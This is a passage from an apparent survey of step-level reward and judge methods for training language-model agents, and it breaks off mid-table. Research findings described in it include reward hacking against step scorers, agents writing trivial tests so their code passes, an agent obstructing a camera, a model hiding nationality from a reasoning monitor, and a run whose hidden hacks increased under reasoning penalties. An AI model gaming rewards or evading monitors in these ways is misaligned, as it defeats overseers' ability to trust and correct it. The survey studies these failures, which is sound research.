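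Another way to separate tied grades is to use the judge's probabilities for all the grades instead of the one it writes. Suppose the judge's most likely grade for two actions is a 4 out of 5:

| Action | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4.2 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 3.8 |

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tests this on whole attempts. In one example, a judge scored the same pair of attempts, one correct and one incorrect, 100 times. Expected grades on a five-point scale produced no ties and put the correct attempt first 69 times. A 20-point scale raised this to 77, although the difference could be chance. Averaging 16 evaluations helped less, raising accuracy at picking the better of two attempts from 74.7% with a single evaluation to 77.5%. Averaging reduces random variation, but not a preference that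 appears in every evaluation.

A rubric divides the judgment into parts. *SeekJudge* gives each attempt at a computer task seven scores from 0 to 100, including scores for completion, redundant steps and the reliability of the evidence for success. It also puts each step into one of nine classes. The separate scores can distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that never had a feasible task. But to combine them into a single reward, someone has to choose weights, and these may not match how much each factor affects success.

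A language model can also write a program that grades steps. Eureka, a 2023 method for simulated robots, has a language model write reward code, trains a robot with it and uses the training results to revise the code. For the vase task, such a program might give 0.5 for holding the vase and 1 for putting it in the safe. Running the program takes almost no compute per step, but the simulator has to provide the facts it checks, and a useful step that it doesn't check gets no reward.

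### Grading with hindsight: MISE

A judge that reads the finished attempt can grade each action using what happened afterwards. *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own model to grade its actions this way. The main test is a text game about finding ingredients and cooking a meal. The judge's prompt contains every action and observation. The judge is told to answer "Good" if an action helps to prepare the meal efficiently and "Bad" if it is inefficient, redundant or counterproductive. A Good is worth +1 and a Bad is worth −1.

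Some mistakes are obvious in hindsight. An agent trained on demonstrations tried 909 times on the test tasks to open doors that were already open, and 665 times after training with these grades. But grading in hindsight can also penalize sensible steps that were unlucky, such as the fruitless look at shelf 5.

The method, called MISE, adds a calibration reward that compares the judge's grades with the environment's score:

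calibration reward = 2 × clip(1.2 − 2 × |share of available points − share of Good actions|, 0, 1) − 1

Here "clip" limits the number to between 0 and 1. If the agent earns 30% of the points and calls 80% of its actions Good, the gap is 0.5 and the reward is −0.6. Any gap up to 0.1 earns the full +1. The formula constrains only how many actions the judge calls Good, so a judge that picks the wrong actions can still earn +1 if the proportion is right. The formula also rewards the two shares for being similar, even though an agent can waste half its turns and still finish the task.

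The table shows the average percentage of each test task that Llama-3-8B agents completed.

| Training | Cooking game | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 31.8 | 20.1 |
| Environment reward only (PPO) | 24.5 | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| Environment reward and uncalibrated grades | 25.6 | 33.7 | 22.8 |
| MISE | 28.9 | 38.2 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 51.1 | 32.4 | 31.4 |

On the cooking game and WebShop, uncalibrated grades added about a point or less to ordinary training, and calibration added more. MISE trained for 48 hours on the cooking game and PPO for 28, so part of the gain might come from the extra computation. Yao and colleagues describe their agents as comparable to GPT-4o on the validation tasks, but in the cooking game the agents had trained on those tasks. GPT-4o did far better than the agents on new cooking tasks.

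The researchers also labelled 764 actions by hand as useful or not. GPT-4o agreed with their labels 85.2% of the time, and the untrained Llama model 67.3%. The Llama model's agreement rose to 72.3% after MISE and fell to 65.9% after training without calibration. The quality of the grades mattered, since training with random grades gave a completion rate of 19.0% on the cooking game, lower than with no grades.

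The Llama judge had an obvious bias toward "inventory" commands, which only list what the agent is carrying. It approved 81% of them. Without calibration, these commands grew from 8.5% to 24.3% of the agent's actions, an early sign that the agent was learning to choose actions the judge would approve. With calibration, they made up 14.3%.

*Self-Credit* (2026) also checks an agent's opinion of its own work against outcomes, but for individual actions. When the agent summarises a long history, it cites the turns it considers critical. The method compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts at the same task to set how much extra weight those turns get in training. It outperformed the strongest existing methods on search questions and longer research tasks.

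### Scoring subtasks: RetroAgent

*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks for a checklist after each attempt instead of a grade for each action. The ALFWorld checklist covers whether the agent found the object, picked it up, changed its state if necessary (for example, by heating it) and put it in the right place. An agent that finds and picks up a vase but runs out of turns before placing it has completed two of the three relevant subtasks and scores 0.67.

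The reward is the amount by which this score exceeds the agent's best success rate so far on the same task:

reward = max(0, subtask score − best group success rate so far)

If the highest success rate in any earlier group was 25%, the unfinished vase attempt earns a reward of 0.42. Once a group has reached 75%, the same attempt earns nothing. The rule is meant to end rewards for partial progress as the agent improves. But the baseline counts only complete successes, so if the agent never succeeds, the baseline stays at zero and the same partial progress keeps earning 0.67.

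RetroAgent gives this reward equally to every step, so the judge helps to rank whole attempts but doesn't credit individual actions, as with *FLARE*. On WebShop, GRPO alone reached a success rate of 66.9%. Changing how the method adds up rewards over an attempt, without a judge, raised this to 74.7%, and adding the judge's subtask scores raised it to 79.7%. The judge therefore accounts for about five points of the 13-point gain. The results varied by about three points between runs.

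The full method also stores written lessons from past attempts and can train the judge. Without this training, the judge became less accurate as the agent improved, even though its prompt included the real outcome. Zhang and colleagues report that its accuracy held up when training rewarded it for correctly predicting success or failure. Giving this objective full weight instead of none raised WebShop success from 75.8% to 82.3%. However, the formula multiplies the judge's reward by the attempt's reward. If a failed attempt earns zero, correctly predicting failure also earns zero, so training favors predicting success every time.

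### A critic that sees the answer: SWEET-RL

A judge may grade better if it knows the solution. In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang et al. (2025) tested this on programming tasks in which an agent has up to ten exchanges with a simulated colleague who can see the reference code. The agent starts with a vague description of a function and has to ask about the details. It succeeds if its final function passes ten hidden tests.

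The critic is a language model that reads the reference code as well as the conversation. Its score for a turn of L tokens is

A = (1/L) × sum of log(probability under the trained critic / probability under its starting model)

Both probabilities depend on the reference code. Zhou and colleagues train the critic on pairs of better and worse attempts, much as iStar does, so that turns in the better attempts get higher scores. The agent then proposes 16 replies at each turn and is trained to prefer a reply the critic ranks in the top half to one it ranks in the bottom half. This step uses only the order of the scores.

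The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 test tasks.

| Training | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4 |
| Imitating successful attempts | 28.2 |
| Preferring better whole attempts | 34.4 |
| SWEET-RL without the reference code | 31.2 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 |
| SWEET-RL without dividing by length | 3.6 |

Without the reference code, using the critic was worse than comparing whole attempts without one. Dividing by length was also essential, because otherwise the agent's replies kept getting shorter.

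Zhou and colleagues prompted the original 8B model, without further training, to compare replies with the same reference code in view. Using it to choose replies gave only a limited improvement. From reading examples, rather than measuring a rate, they found that length and format easily swayed its judgments, so a well-presented reply could score above a useful one. Training the critic on outcomes can correct this weakness, but it requires data. With only 3,000 attempts to learn from, SWEET-RL did worse than a method that compares whole attempts.

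### Teaching a judge to reason: ThinkPRM

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues tested language models that reason at length before judging whether each step of a mathematical solution is correct (*Process Reward Models That Think*, 2025). Without special training, these models were unreliable judges. Changing a few words in the prompt could move their F1 score for finding errors by three or four points. Some started solving the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens and never gave a verdict.

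ThinkPRM addresses this problem by training a model on good examples of checking. A reasoning model wrote many assessments, and the researchers kept 1,000, with about 8,000 step labels in total, that were reasonably short, followed the required format and agreed with the human label on every step. ThinkPRM beat a conventional process reward model trained on about 712,000 labels by 8 percentage points on science questions and 4.5 on programming. With the same number of tokens for reasoning, it also beat its base model without this training by 7.2 points on a set of mathematics problems.

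These gains did not carry over to agents. In Oh and colleagues' tests, the attempts chosen with ThinkPRM-14B were hardly better than average, perhaps because a correct step can still be useless to an agent.

### Self-preference and missing evidence

A judge may also give higher grades to text that it wrote or that sounds like its own. The MISE experiments suggest this bias but don't isolate it. Without calibration, the model graded up to 60% of its own actions Good while completing less of the task than the calibrated model. This shows overconfidence, but showing self-preference would require comparing the model's grades for its own actions with its grades for equally useful actions by another model.

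GPT-4o's higher agreement with the hand labels suggests that using a separate, stronger judge would help. However, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) found that a better judge was not sufficient for long-running agents with open-ended goals, because the judge was limited by the information it was given. If an agent writes that all its tests pass, even an excellent judge may accept the claim unless the test log is in the prompt. The paper therefore gives the evaluator measurements from outside systems instead of the agent's own account.

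### The cost of grading 100 steps

In one software-repair setup that Zhang cites, agents used about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns, or roughly 2,000 per turn. If a judge rereads the whole history at every step of a 100-step attempt, it reads

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports that its agents' runs averaged 9.8 million tokens and $10.80, or about $1.10 per million tokens. The table applies this rough price to several ways of grading.

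| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, full history | 100 | 10.1 million | $11.11 |
| Every step, latest 10 steps only | 100 | 1.9 million | $2.10 |
| Every step, full history, 16 evaluations | 1,600 | 162 million | $178 |
| Whole attempt in one call | 1 | 0.2 million | $0.22 |

With eight attempts per task, as in typical GRPO training, grading every step with the full history would cost about $89 per task. This excludes the judge's reasoning, which would add 100,000 to 500,000 generated tokens for every 100 separate assessments, at ThinkPRM's usual 1,000 to 5,000 tokens each. Reusing the computation for text the judge has already read can reduce the cost considerably.

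Grading the whole attempt at once, as MISE does, is about 50 times cheaper than rereading the history at each step, but the grades arrive too late to stop a bad action. A judge that sees only the latest steps can grade during the attempt, but it may miss, for example, that the agent already searched the same shelf 20 turns earlier. *SeekJudge* cuts the price of each call by training a 9B model on the judgments of larger models. The survey of reward models by Liu and colleagues suggests a cascade for systems that grade many outputs, in which a cheap check handles most cases and a slower judge sees only the rest.

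## What goes wrong when agents are trained on step scores?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to increase the reward that the developer's formula produces, so even reasonable step scores can teach it to do the wrong thing if the formula combines them badly.

### Why summed scores reward extra steps

Suppose a judge scores each step of the vase task from 0 to 1 for how promising it looks, and the developer rewards each attempt with the sum of its scores, plus 1 if it succeeds. The table compares this reward with a potential-based bonus for three invented attempts. The potential is 0.5 at the start and zero at the end, with no discounting.

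| Attempt | Steps × average score | Summed scores + outcome | GRPO advantage | Potential bonus + outcome | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct success | 10 × 0.7 | 8.0 | −1.15 | 0.5 | +0.71 |
| Success with ten harmless extra steps | 20 × 0.7 | 15.0 | −0.14 | 0.5 | +0.71 |
| Failure after long wandering | 50 × 0.5 | 25.0 | +1.29 | −0.5 | −1.41 |

With summed scores, training makes the failure more likely and the direct success less likely. Subtracting 1 from every score would instead reward giving up early. An agent that gave up after one step would get −0.3, while the direct success would total −2. Averaging the scores removes the direct reward for length, but an agent can still dilute a bad step by adding easy steps that score well.

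The potential-based bonus avoids these problems because the changes in potential cancel, so extra steps earn nothing. But the bonus adds −0.5 to every attempt and GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the last column is the same as what GRPO would calculate from the outcome reward alone. To gain anything from the bonus, a developer has to credit steps separately. If each step gets all the reward from that point on, its credit is the outcome minus the potential of the state before it. This makes training less noisy without changing the best policy.

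### Counting only the worst step

Developers who use a process reward model to choose among mathematical solutions often judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, use the same rule for training. In their method, PURE, if step w has the lowest score of n steps, then

credit for step t = lowest score from step t to step n, if t ≤ w; otherwise 0

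An extra step can't raise the minimum, so padding a solution earns nothing. To implement the rule, they reweight each score and then add up the results as usual:

weighted score = score × exp(−score / T) / (sum of exp(−score / T) over all steps)

When T is small, the worst step gets nearly all the weight. The table applies the formula to a solution from their training run. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. The credits do not include the comparison with other solutions.

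| Step | Score | Credit: plain sum | Credit: PURE, T = 1 | Credit: PURE, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
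| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The plain sum of step scores strongly reinforces planning and discourages attempts to carry out the plan. A model trained this way learned to plan without solving anything. At T = 1, PURE gives the largest penalty to the first error. But Cheng and colleagues trained with T = 0.1, where the four good steps before the error get the same penalty as the error. At this setting, PURE works much like an outcome reward that stops at the worst step, so its success is only weak evidence that crediting individual steps helps.

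They trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a process reward model trained on human labels from Lightman and colleagues. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, in percent.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Correct answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores only (PURE) | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
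| PURE, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had dropped to around 30. PURE stayed stable for over 200 steps and needed about 30% as many steps as answer-only training to reach the same accuracy. Nearly all the improvement from step scores alone to 53.3 comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems, so the 53.3 is less impressive than it looks. On the other four benchmarks, the average rose from 45.4 to 46.0.

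PURE delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In every experiment that used only step scores, the model eventually learned to raise its scores without solving problems. In one run, at training step 270, it began to answer with phrases such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. The reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for a polite opening did not reflect the lack of a solution after it. Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems stopped this.

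Another hack came from the baseline, the amount that training subtracts from each score. An early version subtracted an average step score at every step. If that average is 0.1, a four-step solution with a total of 0.8 ends up at +0.4, while a twelve-step solution with the same total ends up at −0.4. The model therefore learned to put its whole solution into one step, which left the reward model no separate steps to score. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by subtracting an average per token instead.

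Outcome rewards can fail too. In a run with doubled step scores, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive solutions as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. The process reward model did not catch the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it.

Using the minimum step score also suits mathematics better than agent tasks, because one wrong line usually invalidates a proof, while an agent can walk to the wrong shelf and recover. PURE would score the whole vase attempt by its most wasteful step, even though the agent went on to find the vase.

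### DeepSeek's objections

In its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It acknowledged that they help rank finished answers and guide searches, but found that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation.

One of DeepSeek's objections was that general reasoning doesn't divide clearly into steps. Agents largely avoid this problem, since each turn ends when the environment responds. DeepSeek also found it hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels would not scale. Rollout labels and scores learned from outcomes avoid the need to judge each step's correctness directly, but they introduce other errors.

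DeepSeek's remaining objection was that a learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes more resources and complicates the process. PRIME and iStar make retraining a routine part of each round, which takes extra computation. Reward hacking remains a problem, and one reason may be that training is likely to change how a model reasons. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that many reward models become less accurate when the difficulty of the questions or the format of the reasoning changes.

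### Letting step scores guide exploration

In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) show the same conflict in an agent. They trained a 1.5B agent on WebShop using only step scores from a model that, as in SPA-RL, divides the final reward among the steps. The agent's success rate rose and then fell while its step reward kept rising, much as in Choudhury's ALFWorld experiments. GRPO used the sum of each attempt's step scores, so crediting the wrong step within an attempt cannot explain the decline; the agent was exploiting errors in the predicted total.

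Their method, RSPO, uses step scores to find new behaviour and outcome rewards to decide what to keep. Each cycle has four stages:

1. A copy of the agent trains on step scores for three updates.
2. The copy attempts a batch of tasks, and the true outcomes replace its step scores.
3. The original agent trains on outcomes for three updates. An eighth of its data comes from the copy's most successful attempts and the rest from its own.
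4. The developer discards the copy and its attempts, and the cycle starts again.

The table shows success rates for a 1.5B model, averaged over three runs, in percent.

| Training method | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with RSPO | WebShop | WebShop with RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.0 | 74.7 | 65.1 | 70.6 |
| GiGPO | 88.8 | 90.4 | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| PPO | 68.0 | 76.6 | 57.3 | 69.3 |

RSPO also improved all six results for a 7B model, by 1.8 to 6.5 points. Many of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but RSPO did better in all twelve comparisons.

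The comparison with GRPO is uneven because RSPO uses more attempts. In three updates, GRPO learns from 384 attempts, whereas a full RSPO cycle requires 896 because the copy also has to train and collect data. One ablation controls for this by training the copy on outcomes instead of step scores. The final agent then reached 64.1% on WebShop, about the same as plain GRPO, so the extra attempts alone don't explain RSPO's gain.

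The copy has to stay close to the original agent. In a separate set of WebShop tests, GRPO reached 61.7% and RSPO reached 66.4% with three updates on step scores, but using five or ten updates eliminated the gain. Adding a large amount of random noise to the scores also eliminated it, lowering the result to 60.9%. The paper calls this drop moderate, but it means RSPO still needs a reasonably accurate scorer.

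*Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses step scores to decide where to sample. Its method, PATR, starts four attempts at a task and pauses them at fixed intervals, every 13 turns for software repair. At each pause, it splits the most promising attempts into two continuations each and stops any attempt whose score is far below the median. GRPO then trains on the whole group using outcome rewards.

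Suppose PATR splits two attempts at each pause and none ends early. A 50-turn task then produces ten attempts from 344 new turns, because the branches share their early steps, while eight separate attempts would take 400. Branching also provides some credit for individual steps. If one continuation succeeds and its sibling fails, the updates to their shared steps partly cancel, and most of the difference in credit goes to the steps after the split.

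FrozenLake is a grid game in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The random tree splits attempts without using their scores. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Sampling method | FrozenLake, 0.5B model | FrozenLake, 3B model | SWE-bench Verified, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts (GRPO) | 66.5 | 66.8 | 22.2 |
| Random tree | 56.3 | 72.7 | 24.8 |
| PATR with progress rules | 75.8 | 74.3 | – |
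| PATR with prompted judge | – | – | 26.0 |
| PATR with process reward model | – | – | 27.2 |

On software repair, the tree itself accounts for about half of PATR's five-point gain. The remaining 2.4 points over random branching amount to 12 of the 500 tasks, which could be chance. The settings matter at least as much, since splitting one attempt into three, instead of two attempts into two, lowered the result to 22.0%, no better than GRPO. The evidence for step scores is stronger on FrozenLake with the smaller model, where random branching did worse than separate attempts. But the scores there came from rules based on the shortest path to the goal, which a software agent's developer does not have.

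An agent trained with PATR gets no reward for a high step score if its attempt fails, which removes the most direct reason to exploit the scorer. But the scores can still affect what the agent learns. Li and colleagues keep stopped attempts in the group as negative examples, so if the scorer wrongly stops an attempt that would have recovered, training discourages actions that might have led to success. PATR stops an attempt only if it scores more than 0.5 below the median, on a scale from 0 to 1, or repeats an action six times, so such mistakes should be rare. Any bias in the scorer also influences which attempts get more continuations, and Li and colleagues warn that their process reward model may favour long responses.

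### Judging steps by foresight

RSPO and PATR rely on the outcome reward to correct bad step scores. This works only if the outcome reward measures what the developer wants. An agent may learn a series of actions that gets a high final reward but that its developer would reject. Potential-based shaping does not prevent this, because it preserves the best policy for the given reward even if that policy exploits a flaw in the reward.

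Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing the link between an early action and later rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits it only with

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an agent's action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must not see what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer judges in advance that each step is worthwhile.

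In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first writes tests for a programming task and then writes code to pass them. It gets one reward for correct tests, even if they are too simple, and another for code that passes. The table uses invented rewards to show the incentive.

| First action | Reward for tests | Later reward for code | Approval | Ordinary credit | MONA credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
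| Varied tests | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Tests that all have the same answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they make the next step easy. MONA leaves that later benefit out of the reward. The overseer only has to see that varied tests are more useful, and doesn't have to recognise the trick.

Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training led the model to write tests that were trivial to pass, so it earned high rewards while its code did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code. In a grid world, an agent trained the ordinary way learned to obstruct a camera so that it could score twice with its blocks, whereas the MONA agent scored once, as intended.

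This restriction rules out many step scores used for agents. Monte Carlo labels, judges that read the finished attempt and scorers trained on outcomes all depend on what the actions led to. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step hacking can return if approval depends on outcomes, even when the agent is trained one step at a time. A judge that grades each action before the environment responds would meet the restriction, as long as it was not trained on the agent's results.

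The drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer judging by foresight would have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they consider the risks it addresses limited for now. Noisy approval still worked well in their tests, but these used two-step language tasks and a small grid world that they designed to contain a hack. The drawback could be much greater for an agent with a hundred turns, since the overseer would have to recognise useful preparation many turns before it produces results.

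MONA also does not stop the agent from exploiting a single judgment, for example by flattering a user or describing a poor action persuasively enough to win approval.

### Scoring actions and scoring reasoning

A judge that reads an agent's whole turn grades its reasoning as well as its action, which can teach the agent to change what it writes instead of what it does. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model reviewed loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for references to the applicant's nationality, which affected loan performance. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in a form the monitor missed. MONA prevented this because the notes and the decision were separate steps, and training gave the notes no credit for the decision. It would not help when the reasoning and the action are in the same turn, because they count as one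 step.

Google ran into a similar problem by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

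If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who looked only at the model's vocabulary would have seen a large improvement even though hacking increased.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change, though the comparison covers only two runs. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

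Scoring only the action avoids this direct pressure. VPR's move-checking programs do this, and IG-Search applies its bonus only to the search query. But even if the judge never sees the reasoning, training still reinforces it when the action earns a high score and the developer applies the resulting advantage to the whole turn.

A developer can still use a judge to detect problems in the reasoning while keeping the judge's verdicts out of the reward. Using those verdicts to choose which attempts to continue, as in PATR, would probably bring back some of the pressure to write reasoning that sounds acceptable, because attempts with such reasoning would supply more of the training data.

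## Why are results hard to compare across papers?

Papers that propose a step score almost always report a gain over GRPO. But their experiments differ in much more than the score, so ranking the methods by these gains would be a mistake.

### What changes along with the score

The table lists the main differences, with examples from the methods already described. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

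| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Base model | SDPO beat GRPO with larger models but lost to it with Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Training data | Teams count 3,194 or 2,059 training tasks in ScienceWorld |
| Information used in training | BEACON uses ScienceWorld's subgoal signals and GRPO does not |
| Number of attempts | One cycle of RSPO takes 896 attempts, while GRPO uses 384 for the same number of updates |
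| How the score enters the loss | iStar reached 81.3% with step scores merged into the outcome reward and 89.1% with separate step advantages |
| Number of seeds | BEACON's results come from one seed and iStar's from three |
| Choice of checkpoint | Zou and colleagues report the best three checkpoints in a row, while other teams report the last one |
| Test tasks | SDPO gained 23.1 points on its training problems and lost 2.5 on new ones |

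These effects can be larger than the gains papers report. In a single-run test of iStar, changing how the score entered the loss made a difference of about eight points, while iStar's lead over GRPO in the main results was 6.4 points.

According to Zhang, a valid comparison must change only the credit-assignment method and keep the same base model, data, optimizer, number of attempts, task version, test for success, method of restoring states and plan for measuring uncertainty. Few agent papers even use the same benchmark.

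### One baseline in six papers

GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld is the closest thing to a common reference point. The table lists the rates reported in six papers from 2026. The last three rows come from *More Methods, Better Agents?*, an October comparison of eleven training methods. ALFWorld's "seen" test games are set in rooms that appear in training, and its "unseen" games in new rooms.

| Source of the score | Model | GRPO success (%) | Notes |
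|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 7B | 77.6 | Probably copied from the GiGPO paper |
| BEACON | 1.5B | 72.8 | Probably copied from the GiGPO paper |
| RSPO | 1.5B | 69.0 | Average of three runs |
| AgentOPSD | Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0 | Same figures as PCSD |
| AgentOPSD | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2 | |
| PCSD | Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0 | GiGPO's data split; same figures as AgentOPSD |
| PCSD | Qwen2.5-3B | 70.9 | Unseen games |
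| PCSD | Qwen3-1.7B | 46.1 | GiGPO's data split |
| Eleven-method comparison | Qwen3.5-2B | 28.5 | All 140 seen games |
| Eleven-method comparison | Qwen3.5-4B | 82.1 | All 140 seen games |
| Eleven-method comparison | Qwen3.5-9B | 62.7 | All 140 seen games |

The scores range from 28.5% to 82.1%, and model size does not explain the differences, since a 1.5B model in one paper scores higher than a 9B model in another. A method that reaches 80% could therefore be much better than GRPO or slightly worse, depending on which paper's GRPO score it is compared with.

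The GRPO figures in HCAPO and BEACON are identical to those that Feng and colleagues published with GiGPO in 2025. Copying a baseline saves computation but brings in another team's setup. If BEACON's GRPO score comes from another team's run, differences between the two setups may explain why BEACON beat GRPO by seven points on WebShop even without its milestone term. The full method gains 18.8 points on WebShop over GRPO, but 11.5 over BEACON without the milestone term.

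AgentOPSD and PCSD report identical GRPO scores for the 3B model in each of the six ALFWorld task categories, which would be very unlikely if each team had trained its own agent. The papers share a co-author, so the teams may have shared the runs. Their ALFWorld scores for SDAR also match in every category, although PCSD states that its team reimplemented SDAR. PCSD's ablation without distillation also has the same scores as GRPO.

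The category scores also suggest that the agents in PCSD's table played different games. The scores in each row are consistent with 128 games, but GRPO's fit 21 heating tasks and PCSD's fit 12. This difference in task mix has little effect on the overall score, since GRPO would score about 75.5% with PCSD's mix. But two agents tested on separate samples of 128 games can easily differ by four or five points by chance. Chance could therefore explain PCSD's 6.2-point lead over SDAR, though its 15.6-point lead over GRPO is too large for that.

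AgentOPSD's results on search questions show how much one doubtful baseline figure can matter. Wang and colleagues average accuracy over seven question sets and give each set equal weight, including Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. On Bamboogle, the untrained 3B model scores 59.7%, the GRPO agent 26.4% and the AgentOPSD agent 68.1%. GRPO raised accuracy on the other six sets, so it is unlikely to have more than halved it on Bamboogle, and the 26.4% probably comes from a different test procedure. Without Bamboogle, AgentOPSD's average lead over GRPO falls from 10.3 points to 3.9 with the 3B model, and from 7.2 to 2.5 with the 7B model.

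The printed averages for AgentOPSD are also slightly higher than the averages of its seven scores. For the 7B model, the printed average is 49.2, but the scores average 48.8. The lower figure would put AgentOPSD just below SDAR and RLSD, which both average 49.0, instead of just above them.

Finally, teams may use the name GRPO for versions that train the agent differently. In the usual formula, each attempt counts once when GRPO calculates the group's average reward. In *More Methods, Better Agents?*, each attempt counts once per turn. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed in 15 turns each and the other six fail after 50 turns, with a reward of 10 for success. The usual formula gives the successes an advantage of +1.73 and the failures −0.58. Counting every turn gives +3.16 and −0.32, because the long failures lower the average.

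### How papers report budgets, uncertainty and cost

Zhang examined 42 papers in full, 15 on reasoning and 27 on agents or groups of agents. The table shows how many reported each item.

| Item | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline that uses whole-attempt rewards | 40 yes, 2 no |
| Same model, data and budget as the baseline | 19 fully, 21 partly, 2 not applicable |
| Ablation of the credit-assignment method | 39 yes, 3 no |
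| Uncertainty | 10 repeated the training, 7 repeated only the evaluation, 4 used another method or were unclear, 21 reported none |
| Extra cost of the method | 21 gave a number, 2 gave an indirect measure, 12 described it in words, 6 did not report it, 1 not applicable |

Nearly every paper had a baseline and an ablation, but fewer than half fully matched the baseline's model, data and budget. Only ten repeated the training. A developer choosing a method needs to know whether a second agent, trained the same way with a different seed, would do equally well. Repeating the evaluation cannot show this, because it only measures how much one trained agent's score varies between tests.

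Repeated training was more common in the agent papers (9 of 27) than in the reasoning papers (1 of 15), even though agents usually cost more to train. The sample was not random, and a missing error bar does not mean that a method fails. In an earlier version of the survey, Zhang compiled the gains that papers reported, but later removed the list because the numbers were not comparable.

Self-distillation for agents has the same gaps. *More Methods, Better Agents?* tests ten self-distillation methods from nine papers. One of those papers repeated its evaluations, four examined training failures, three measured cost, and none did all three. New papers also appear quickly. The same study counts 47 on distillation for agents in the 90 days to September 22, 2026.

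### Eleven methods under one protocol

The comparison covered GRPO and ten self-distillation methods for training agents on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop and search questions. It used Qwen3.5 models with 2B, 4B and 9B parameters, which gives 12 settings and 132 training runs of 100 steps each. The runs took a total of 12,124 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Each final agent then attempted the same 140 household games, 200 science tasks, 128 shopping goals or 3,125 questions eight times.

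In most of the methods, the teacher is a copy of the agent that is given a written skill. The table shows how each method uses the teacher and the method's average score over the 12 settings. Wins, losses and ties are against GRPO, and the last column gives the average training time relative to GRPO.

| Method | Use of the teacher | Average score | Wins / losses / ties | Largest loss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
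| PCSD | Extra loss | 54.26 | 6 / 5 / 1 | −8.3 | 1.17 |
| AgentOPSD | Reweights turns | 51.34 | 6 / 5 / 1 | −16.5 | 1.19 |
| GRPO | None | 49.68 | – | – | 1.00 |
| OCSD | Reweights tokens | 49.50 | 6 / 6 / 0 | −29.7 | 1.00 |
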